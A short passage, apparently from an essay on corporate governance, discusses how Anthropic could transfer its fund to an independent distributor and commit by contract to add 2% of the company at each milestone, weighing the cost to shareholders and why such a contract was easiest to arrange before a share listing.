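However, an independent distributor could be just as free to change its programmes as Anthropic's fund is. Anthropic could transfer the fund to such a body and sign a contract to add 2% at each milestone. Each addition would cost shareholders little. If the company's value had just risen by 50%, giving away 2% of the company would still leave them with a gain of 47%. The cost would add up over many milestones, though, and would be far more likely to fall due than a payment under the Windfall Clause, so investors would want to know about it before they bought shares. The contract was therefore easiest to arrange before the listing, because Anthropic's public shareholders have now bought their shares on the understanding that the extra 2% is optional.
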